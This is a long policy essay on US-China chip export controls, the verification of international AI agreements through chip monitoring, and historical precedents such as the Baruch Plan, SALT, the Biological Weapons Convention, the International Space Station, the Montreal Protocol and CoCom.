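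"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. That is plenty for many businesses but far too few to train a leading model, since developers use tens of thousands of chips or more for that. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings.

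The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects. Its licence requirement denies access, and American officials could use the records suppliers are expected to keep to learn who is using the chips, even where they decide not to block anyone. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers keep these records to show that they did not know of a forbidden use. The records cover how data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

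In Keohane and Nye's terms, Washington has targeted China's ability to adjust. Chinese companies had reduced their losses by renting abroad, and the rule is meant to bring those losses back. The American government accuses China of doing the same to American companies. Its advisory, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), warned that companies could face penalties under Decree 834 of China's State Council for trying to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Another decree threatens companies that look for critical minerals elsewhere. The advisory gives only the American account of Chinese law, and the only enforcement it describes is Beijing's use of a different decree to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations. But if the account is right, each government is trying to keep the other dependent while reducing its own dependence.

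The American rule may also damage expectations of future trade, which are central to Copeland's theory. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review reports that BIS now claims its October 2023 rule had already prohibited the rentals. A Chinese company that followed the published guidance has therefore learned that Washington may reinterpret its rules afterwards, which gives it a good reason to buy Chinese chips next time, even if American ones are better and legal.

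### Whether the truce shows restraint or preparation

Beijing first threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the restrictions, which the Commerce Ministry said departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, Beijing extended the mineral suspension, although it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

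A liberal can argue that mutual vulnerability restrained both governments, because Washington would not risk another cut in rare earths and Beijing would not risk its exports or its remaining access to American technology. Bessent said after the rule that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute from disrupting the truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip restriction went further. This resembles the earlier example in which a threat prevents a complete break but not a smaller restriction.

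Other motives could explain the same restraint. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington before it, according to The Straits Times. China may also be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices". That interpretation is generous to Washington, since the Treasury, which leads on relations with China, helped write the rule. But it may be useful to Beijing because it lets Xi object to the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word.

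The other reading is that both governments are using the truce to prepare for a break. China is developing its own chips and leaving American ones unsold. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that Trump promoted deals in Manila in November to make the United States, India, Australia and Japan less reliant on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. American defence companies are barred from buying magnets made in China or from Chinese materials from 1 January 2027, according to a trade journal cited in *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, an article on a German investors' website. The article also reports that only 9.6 per cent of China's magnet exports went to the United States in the first eight months of 2026, the lowest share in the series. The low share doesn't prove that American buyers had found other suppliers, because Chinese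 licensing could have held exports back.

The truce has also not stopped China from adding controls on new technologies. On 30 November it announced that exporters of certain legged robots and their components would need licences from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives military uses such as reconnaissance as the reason. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* calls the move tit-for-tat after American restrictions on foreign robots in July. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, so China may have found another hub. But using it also hurts Chinese companies, and shares in the manufacturer Unitree fell by as much as 9.2 per cent.

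The two readings are compatible, because vulnerability can make a country hold back now and also prepare for a later break. Suppose a break in economic ties would cost each country 20 today, and each reduces that cost by 4 a year by finding other suppliers. A restriction worth 10 that would certainly cause a break is not worthwhile after two years, when the break would still cost 12, but it is after three, when the break would cost 8. If China reduced its cost by 4 a year and the United States by only 2, the restriction would become worthwhile for China first. The United States could anticipate this and would have a reason to slow China's adjustment or to act early itself.

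If vulnerability is producing lasting restraint, both governments would probably renew the truce in January, and Washington would probably enforce the remote-access rule gently. A renewal for longer than two months would be stronger evidence of restraint. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the first evidence on enforcement should come in February 2027. If the governments are mainly preparing for a break, they would probably agree to short extensions while spending heavily on substitutes, and whichever developed substitutes first would probably become more willing to impose new restrictions.

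Another extension in January would fit both readings, but chip purchases would be better evidence. If Chinese companies order large numbers of H200s now that renting is harder, they still depend on American chips and are prepared to keep doing so. If they continue to refuse a better chip that they could legally buy, they are accepting worse chips to become independent, or Beijing is making them do so. If the American government is willing to enforce the magnet ban even when this delays weapons production, that would be a similar sign that it is seeking independence.

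The evidence so far slightly favours preparation. Neither country has behaved as if it wanted to stay vulnerable, and their extensions have lasted only about two months. VOA reported that Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods the day after China extended the mineral suspension. This suggests that Washington was not very afraid of losing the truce, although officials may have thought the tariff would stay within the truce's terms.

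### Why a trade truce may not make AI safer

Even a lasting truce would not necessarily lead to cooperation on AI risk, because it punishes a government for cutting off minerals or raising tariffs but not when its companies release an unsafe model. To give governments a reason to cooperate on AI risk, Washington and Beijing would have to link the two issues, so that breaking an AI agreement put trade at risk. They have linked the talks to some extent. *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (The National, 2026) reported that in September they announced the truce extension, the tariff cuts and an AI dialogue together, but announcing them together does not make any of them depend on the others. Linking the issues would also let disputes over one disrupt talks on the other, and The Straits Times suggested that the dispute over chips might affect the first official talks on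 AI safety.

Companies that profit from trade have little stake in AI safety. Liberal international relations theorists expect exporters to lobby for good relations, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the industry's most prominent opponent of controls on chip exports to China. Selling more chips might make the American and Chinese economies more dependent on each other, which could make war less likely. But it would also help Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close rival can tempt the leader to cut corners on safety.

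Cutting China off from American chips makes AI safety agreements harder to verify. While Chinese developers use American chips in foreign data centres, suppliers and operators hold records of who rents how much computing power. With Beijing's consent, inspectors could use these records to check compliance with an agreement on large training runs. If Chinese developers move to domestic chips in domestic data centres, the records will no longer cover them, and checking compliance would require inspectors inside China.

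## Which weapons technologies rivals have managed to control

Governments have sometimes let a rival's inspectors in, but have often refused. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute part of the difference to the technology inspectors would have to examine. They listed 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves, from firearms to cyber weapons, and studied how states had tried to limit each one. Five changed so much over time that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two episodes, giving them 29 to compare.

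Nearly all of these technologies have civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the weapon looks different from its civilian counterpart, comes from different factories, is kept in different places and takes a long time to convert. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

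### Detecting cheating without revealing secrets

When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, a state has to inspect more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals much that the agreement does not cover. Inspectors who check a civilian drone factory for armed drones might also learn how it makes power systems for commercial drones and which buildings to target in a war.

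Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a state, which will sign only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat and loses less than 5 by revealing its own secrets. Here are some invented figures for three kinds of monitoring:

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat if uses are easy to distinguish | Chance if they are hard to distinguish | Secrets lost if the technology is niche | Secrets lost if it is widely used |
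|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 70% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Short visits to agreed sites | 80% | 45% | 1 | 4 |
| Full access | 95% | 80% | 3 | 12 |

If the weapon is easy to distinguish, satellites are enough to verify compliance, and the state can sign an agreement no matter how widely it uses the technology. If the weapon is hard to distinguish, verification requires full access. The resulting loss is 3 for a niche technology, so the agreement is still worthwhile, but 12 for a widely used one, so it is not. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone".

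States in the dead zone could still reach an agreement if both feared the weapon enough. If that fear made the agreement worth 15 to them, for example, they would accept a loss of 12. Vaynman and Volpe leave such motives out of their theory to isolate the effect of the technology.

### What happened to each kind of technology

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche** | Long-range missiles since 1970 (agreements in 2 of 2 episodes) | Nuclear technology (3 of 6) |
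| **Widely used** | Warships (16 of 16, including 3 imposed on defeated countries) | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970 (1 of 5) |

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on the missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Other research, some of it by Vaynman herself, attributes the agreement more to better spy satellites. Both changes would have made cheating easier to detect.

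Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear companies, yet it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Those inspections helped convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

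Many navies and companies use ships, so inspecting shipyards would reveal a lot. But battleships are easy to recognise by their heavy guns and armour, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections. The treaties did not last, because Japan left the system in 1936, and being able to see violations does not help once a member no longer wants the agreement.

Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit as space technology improved. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. By the 1980s, both armies and businesses depended on satellites. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American space shuttle as a potential weapon. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to prove it. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

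States have also reduced the risk to their secrets by limiting when and where inspectors can look. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and allowed intrusive inspections, but only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

### How strong the pattern is

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, but some of those judgements are open to question. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores, since both have niche military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and both are common in civilian industry. Yet they place only biotechnology in the dead zone. This placement happens to match the results, as chemical weapons have an inspection regime and biological weapons do not. They also count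 motor vehicles as strong support, although their table lists no attempt to limit them. That leaves three technologies in the dead zone (cyber weapons, drones and space weapons) over which states considered agreements and reached none.

The nuclear example is also limited evidence about equal rivals, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to inspect each other's missiles until the INF Treaty, nearly twenty years after the NPT.

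### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs that a system is military would be hidden in its code, and a government that showed the code to a rival might reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and products. They think this would obstruct limits on military AI even if both governments wanted them.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, however. Vaynman and Volpe excluded both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only make other weapons better. They believe including these would have made their results look stronger, because no international agreements limit them. But they also think states had little to gain from such limits. Their prediction for AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they used to test it.

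Researchers who want to verify AI agreements mostly propose monitoring chips, which avoids having to read a rival's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a ban on dangerous AI is unworkable for now because people understand the dangers poorly, so it proposes checking for large training runs instead, which are easier to recognise than dangerous models. But a chip count cannot show whether the resulting model will guide a missile or answer customers' questions, so it could verify a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a limit on military AI.

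In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work for thousands of advanced chips running for months. A state would declare what it used its chips for. Verifiers would check the declared models and any test results, confirm that known data centres had no undeclared activity, and search for hidden data centres. They could use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Some of the devices would analyse data confidentially and report only whether the state had complied. In the invented figures above, this might reduce the loss from 12, under full access, to less than 5, which would take large training runs out of the dead zone.

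The devices for technical checks do not yet work well enough, and Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them unless substantial further research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. China might also distrust security features inside chips that Nvidia designed.

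Nuclear weapons are in some ways easier to inspect than AI. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equally objective test for harmful behaviour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips. It also cites Baker's more hopeful argument that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than the nuclear verification states have already managed.

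Finding hidden chips may be the weakest part of such a system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so governments could find more. But satellites can reliably detect only data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit in the American remote-access rule is equivalent to about 760 H200s, so a data centre could exceed it and still be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

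The problem grows if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could still monitor known data centres and new chips, because only a few companies make advanced chips, but that searches for hidden ones would fail. Research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher notes that many ideas fail at larger scale, so developers still need big experiments to find out which work. But an agreement that relied only on monitoring big data centres would miss much of the early research.

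Some of the tools for monitoring international agreements may be developed first for export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these checks could be in place in about a year, and suggest that they could also help to monitor international agreements. But Beijing may be reluctant to accept tools that Washington developed to restrict China's access to chips.

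Vaynman and Volpe propose another way around the dead zone, which is to regulate what states do with a technology instead of whether they have it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons, which is much easier to observe than producing them. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. The Shenzhen understanding also concerns conduct, but outsiders cannot easily observe that conduct.

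### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would license atomic activities, and inspectors would look for violations. According to Time magazine, no country could veto the inspectors' findings in the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Baruch added automatic punishment to an earlier American proposal.

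The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should act first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the corresponding controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Each proposal put the risk on the other country. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

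The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

An article published by the IAEA called the failure of the talks on international control a "tragedy of mutual distrust". Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that distrust was only part of the reason. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification. But the crash programme to build a bomb, which he had ordered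 in August 1945, continued throughout the talks. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

If Gromyko was right, the United States and the Soviet Union were closer to a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game. Neither more trust nor better inspections would have been enough, because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, though better inspections might have made his refusal more obvious.

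### Agreements in the middle of rivalry

Later agreements required less. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. A hotline needs no inspections, because each government can tell whether it works. The leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

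The superpowers wanted the NPT, signed in 1968, partly because it restricted other countries. It let them keep their nuclear weapons while almost everyone else promised not to acquire any. Neither had to worry much that the other would gain more from the treaty, since a German or Japanese bomb would have complicated both their positions. This approach has some promise for AI, because Washington and Beijing could agree to keep dangerous AI abilities from terrorists or smaller states without limiting themselves. However, those states might object, and open-weight models would make the agreement hard to enforce.

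The first SALT agreements limited the superpowers' missile launchers despite their hostility elsewhere. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed them in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, where Soviet ships unloaded. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellite images didn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreements left that number unrestricted. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles. When negotiators limit only what they can verify, rivals may shift their competition to things that are harder to check. In AI, a cap on large training runs could similarly encourage developers to look for ways to get more from smaller ones.

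### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, much of it run by Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. This cover was plausible because factories can use similar equipment to grow microbes for vaccines and for weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in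 1992.

States later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would catch few cheats and could expose secrets from its biodefence work and its companies. This matches what Vaynman and Volpe expect in the dead zone. The convention is an exception to the rule that such agreements fail, but only in the sense that a treaty exists. States signed it because they left out verification.

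### The cost of paying with technology

The NPT also offered its members help with civilian nuclear technology. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow asked whether such help made weapons programmes more likely. They used records of the IAEA's technical cooperation projects and statistically controlled for other factors that might lead a state to want a bomb. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to have weapons programmes.

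This does not prove that the help caused the programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has reason to request fuel-cycle projects, and its intentions are hard to measure. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a few countries can have a large effect on the result. Even a large relative increase could leave the risk low. If help doubled the yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.5 to 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 recipients would still not start one in a given year.

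The finding also leaves out countries that joined the NPT and accepted inspections because of the help it offered. If several of them would otherwise have built weapons, the bargain reduced proliferation overall, even if the help aided some weapons programmes. Brown and Kaplow's distinction between kinds of help is therefore more useful than judging all sharing as good or bad. Training doctors to use radiation helps a weapons programme much less than training engineers to process nuclear fuel.

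Governments could make a similar distinction when they offer AI as a reward for accepting limits. Baker and colleagues discuss rules under which a state gives others remote access to a model, with checks that the model is the one promised. The recipient gets the model's answers but not its parameters, and the supplier can cut off access if the recipient breaks the agreement. The recipient could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on those answers.

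### Whether states sign only what they already intend

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection that states mostly promise what they expect to do anyway fits the American signature on the Biological Weapons Convention well. The Soviet Union presents a different problem because it signed without intending to comply.

Vaynman and Volpe avoid one form of the selection problem by including failed talks as well as treaties. In their best comparison, from June 1979, the superpowers signed the second SALT agreement but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. The governments and their level of distrust were the same in both cases, which suggests that the technology affected the outcome.

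In a private meeting in August 1977, before the talks on anti-satellite weapons began, senior American officials recognised that verification would be extremely difficult. This is some evidence that verification was not just an excuse for officials who wanted to keep the weapons, since they had less reason to invent the problem in private. The Reagan administration's 1984 report to Congress also called a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, but it is weak evidence because it was a public defence of policy.

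This comparison helps to explain which agreements states reach, but it does not show that the agreements changed how states behaved. Stronger evidence would be a state giving up weapons it had already paid for, and the INF Treaty comes closest to providing it. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection, many of them deployed within the previous decade. Gorbachev was cutting other forces without a treaty, so he might have removed some of the missiles anyway. But he would have had less reason to destroy them all, and Washington had little reason to destroy its own without proof that he was doing the same.

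## When scientific and civil cooperation survived rivalry

Some scientific and civil cooperation between rivals has continued through wars, but some has collapsed even though people on both sides lost by it. Rivals who share research or run a space station together gain from the work itself, which may make this cooperation last longer than arms treaties, under which states give up something they might want in a war. The science boycott after the First World War, the space station, the ozone treaty and the Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc show why some cooperation lasted and some did not.

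### The boycott of German science

Before 1914, European governments were rivals, but their scientists read the same journals and attended the same conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, describe how this cooperation ended. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, published a manifesto defending Germany's conduct of the war. Chemists on both sides worked on poison gas. Around the end of the war, Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which barred scientists in Germany and its wartime partners from international associations and meetings.

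Scientists organised this boycott themselves, whereas the American researchers who recently gave up Chinese partners did so because they feared their own government. In 1919 German scientists could not attend any international conference. The ban still covered about half of conferences in 1924 and 1925, and the council ended the boycott in June 1926. Journals also took longer to arrive. A German chemistry journal that had reached Harvard's library in 26 days before the war took about 500 days in 1917 and still took 100 in the early 1920s.

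Iaria and colleagues measured how much less scientists used research from the enemy side after the First World War began. In 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930, they sorted references to recent work by whether the research came from the author's own country, a foreign country on the same side, or the enemy side. After 1914, the share of references to enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for home research.

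Citations to enemy research fell by less than the roughly 85 per cent decline they describe. That figure comes from dividing 22 points by the enemy side's prewar share, but the 22 points measure how much the gap between the home and enemy shares grew. If, for example, the home share rose from 61 to 71 per cent and the enemy share fell from 26 to 14 per cent, the gap would grow by 22 points, but the enemy share would fall by slightly less than half.

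Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war, which suggests that they mostly did not know about the newer ones, rather than having read them and refused to cite them.

To measure how this affected scientists' output, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the enemy side with those who had relied on leading research from home. They defined leading research as the 1 per cent of papers later cited most. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' references to such papers were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Using data on 8,734 scientists, they estimated that biochemists' output after 1914 fell by about a third, or 0.15 papers a year, relative to biologists'. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top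 3 per cent.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of the harm done by severed scientific ties, but it does not isolate the boycott's effect. The output estimate covers 1914 to 1930, which includes the war, when journals were slowest to arrive. The results hold when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists or adjust for war deaths. A comparison with scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side is less conclusive. Their output fell only about half as much, but for the top 1 per cent of research the difference could be due to chance.

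AI researchers can read a foreign paper the day it appears online, so a political dispute is unlikely to delay their reading by 100 days. But when a company stops publishing its best work, they lose access to it, much as scientists lost access to foreign research after 1914. Much of the damage then came from losing a small number of excellent papers, so the total number of joint or open AI papers could stay high while scientists lost access to the research that mattered most.

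### From Apollo–Soyuz to the space station

In May 1972, after the race to the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock two of their spacecraft in orbit. Engineers from both countries designed a compatible docking mechanism. The spacecraft also needed an airlock, because the American crew breathed pure oxygen at low pressure and the Soviet crew breathed something closer to ordinary air. Apollo and Soyuz docked in July 1975 and spent about two days together.

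The two countries shared little more than they needed to connect the spacecraft, but they also learned about each other. American astronauts, for example, visited the Soviet launch site at Baikonur. Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that Washington kept some channels open during the space race partly to learn about the Soviets. But neither country needed the other after the mission. Plans for another joint mission failed as relations worsened, and in 1982 the Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in response to martial law in Poland. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

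The International Space Station has been much harder to leave. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries' missile programmes. The Russian segment provides much of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, and the American segment supplies much of the electricity. At least one person from each country must be on board at all times to operate the two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*.

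When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. At the time, American astronauts could reach it only in Russian capsules. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's deputy prime minister, suggested that they use a trampoline, but Russia kept selling them seats. In July 2022, less than five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment.

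That arrangement has outlasted several Russian threats to leave. In July 2026 Russia agreed to keep operating the station through 2030, two years longer than its previous commitment (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). In October Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said Russia and its partners were discussing an extension to 2032 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*).

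Trust between governments does not explain this record well, because the partnership continued after trust collapsed. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its cooperation with Russia on a Mars rover but remained Russia's partner on the International Space Station. Its members distrusted Russia equally in both projects. Leaving the rover project delayed the mission by years and added expense, whereas a break over the station could have meant losing a working laboratory with people on board.

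The crews and engineers still need to trust each other in a more limited way, because they rely on each other's spacecraft and technical judgement. NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, disagree about how dangerous the air leaks in a Russian tunnel are. SpacePolicyOnline.com reports that in June 2026, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared to make repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant, which has not solved the problem. Mutual dependence gives both agencies a reason to stay, but it does not settle this disagreement.

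China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011 an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China, with narrow exceptions. In 2013 NASA officials misapplied the law and turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference. They reversed the decision after American scientists threatened a boycott, and the NeurIPS organisers made a similar reversal in 2026. China had approved plans for its own station in 1992, so the law did not cause it to build Tiangong, which it completed in 2022. But the law made it harder for the American and Chinese space programmes to develop the kind of mutual dependence that kept NASA and Roscosmos working together.

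American and Chinese AI developers have no joint project like the International Space Station, which neither the United States nor Russia can run alone. They depend on each other for chips and minerals, but both governments are trying to reduce that dependence. Washington brought Russia into the station project when relations were good, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a similar arrangement on AI now.

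### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. American and European companies competed to sell CFCs, and their governments disagreed about how fast to cut production. American producers feared that the US government would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, so they had a reason to support international limits.

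The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. Members later agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

Three things changed countries' incentives to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined soon after it was created. Chemical companies could also develop these substitutes at an affordable cost.

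Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out, but would lose 6 if every other country joined and restricted trade with it. If its losses are proportional to the share of its trade partners that have joined, it does better to join once that share exceeds half. If the fund pays it 1.5 for joining, the threshold falls to a quarter. Early members therefore make joining more attractive to others. Cheaper substitutes also make joining more attractive, because they reduce what a country saves by staying out.

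The United States hardly needed these incentives. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the long-run benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. American policy was therefore close to harmony in Keohane's sense. It was harder to persuade countries that valued the benefits less or could not afford the cuts.

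AI most clearly lacks substitutes. A refrigerator maker could change chemicals and still sell refrigerators, but a company or an army that gives up the most capable AI has no safer product that does the same work. A fund could help poorer countries test AI systems, but lack of money is not what keeps Washington and Beijing from agreeing. Trade penalties are possible because a few companies make the advanced chips. However, Washington already withholds the best chips from China, so it would have to offer to relax its controls instead of threatening to impose them.

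CFCs are also easier to detect than secret AI development because they can be measured in the air far from their source. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. A year later, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without having to enter a factory there. Emissions then fell.

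### CoCom and cooperation against a rival

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also led Western countries to cooperate with one another. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work around 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including most NATO countries and Japan. Its members met in Paris to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, but they never signed a treaty because some governments did not want to draw attention to the restrictions. During the Korean War, they created a related group, ChinCom, which imposed stricter limits on China and became part of CoCom in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*.

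CoCom needed cooperation because its members' companies competed for sales. If one country refused to sell a machine and another sold it, the first lost business and the Soviet Union got the machine anyway. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains why conditions still favoured cooperation. Most members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of their total trade. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that American influence depended on the allies' trust in Washington's promises to defend them.

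Even so, members often undermined the controls. In the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Together with a Norwegian company, it supplied technology that made Soviet submarines quieter. American analysts discovered the sale in 1987 after noticing the new propellers, long after they could have stopped it.

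European governments also resisted American attempts at enforcement. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to fulfil their contracts.

Writers disagree about whether CoCom achieved its purpose. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that for practical purposes it worked. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful, citing a Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. They think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its factories were bad at using the technology it obtained. The controls may still have slowed Soviet progress, but their effect is hard to separate from that of central planning.

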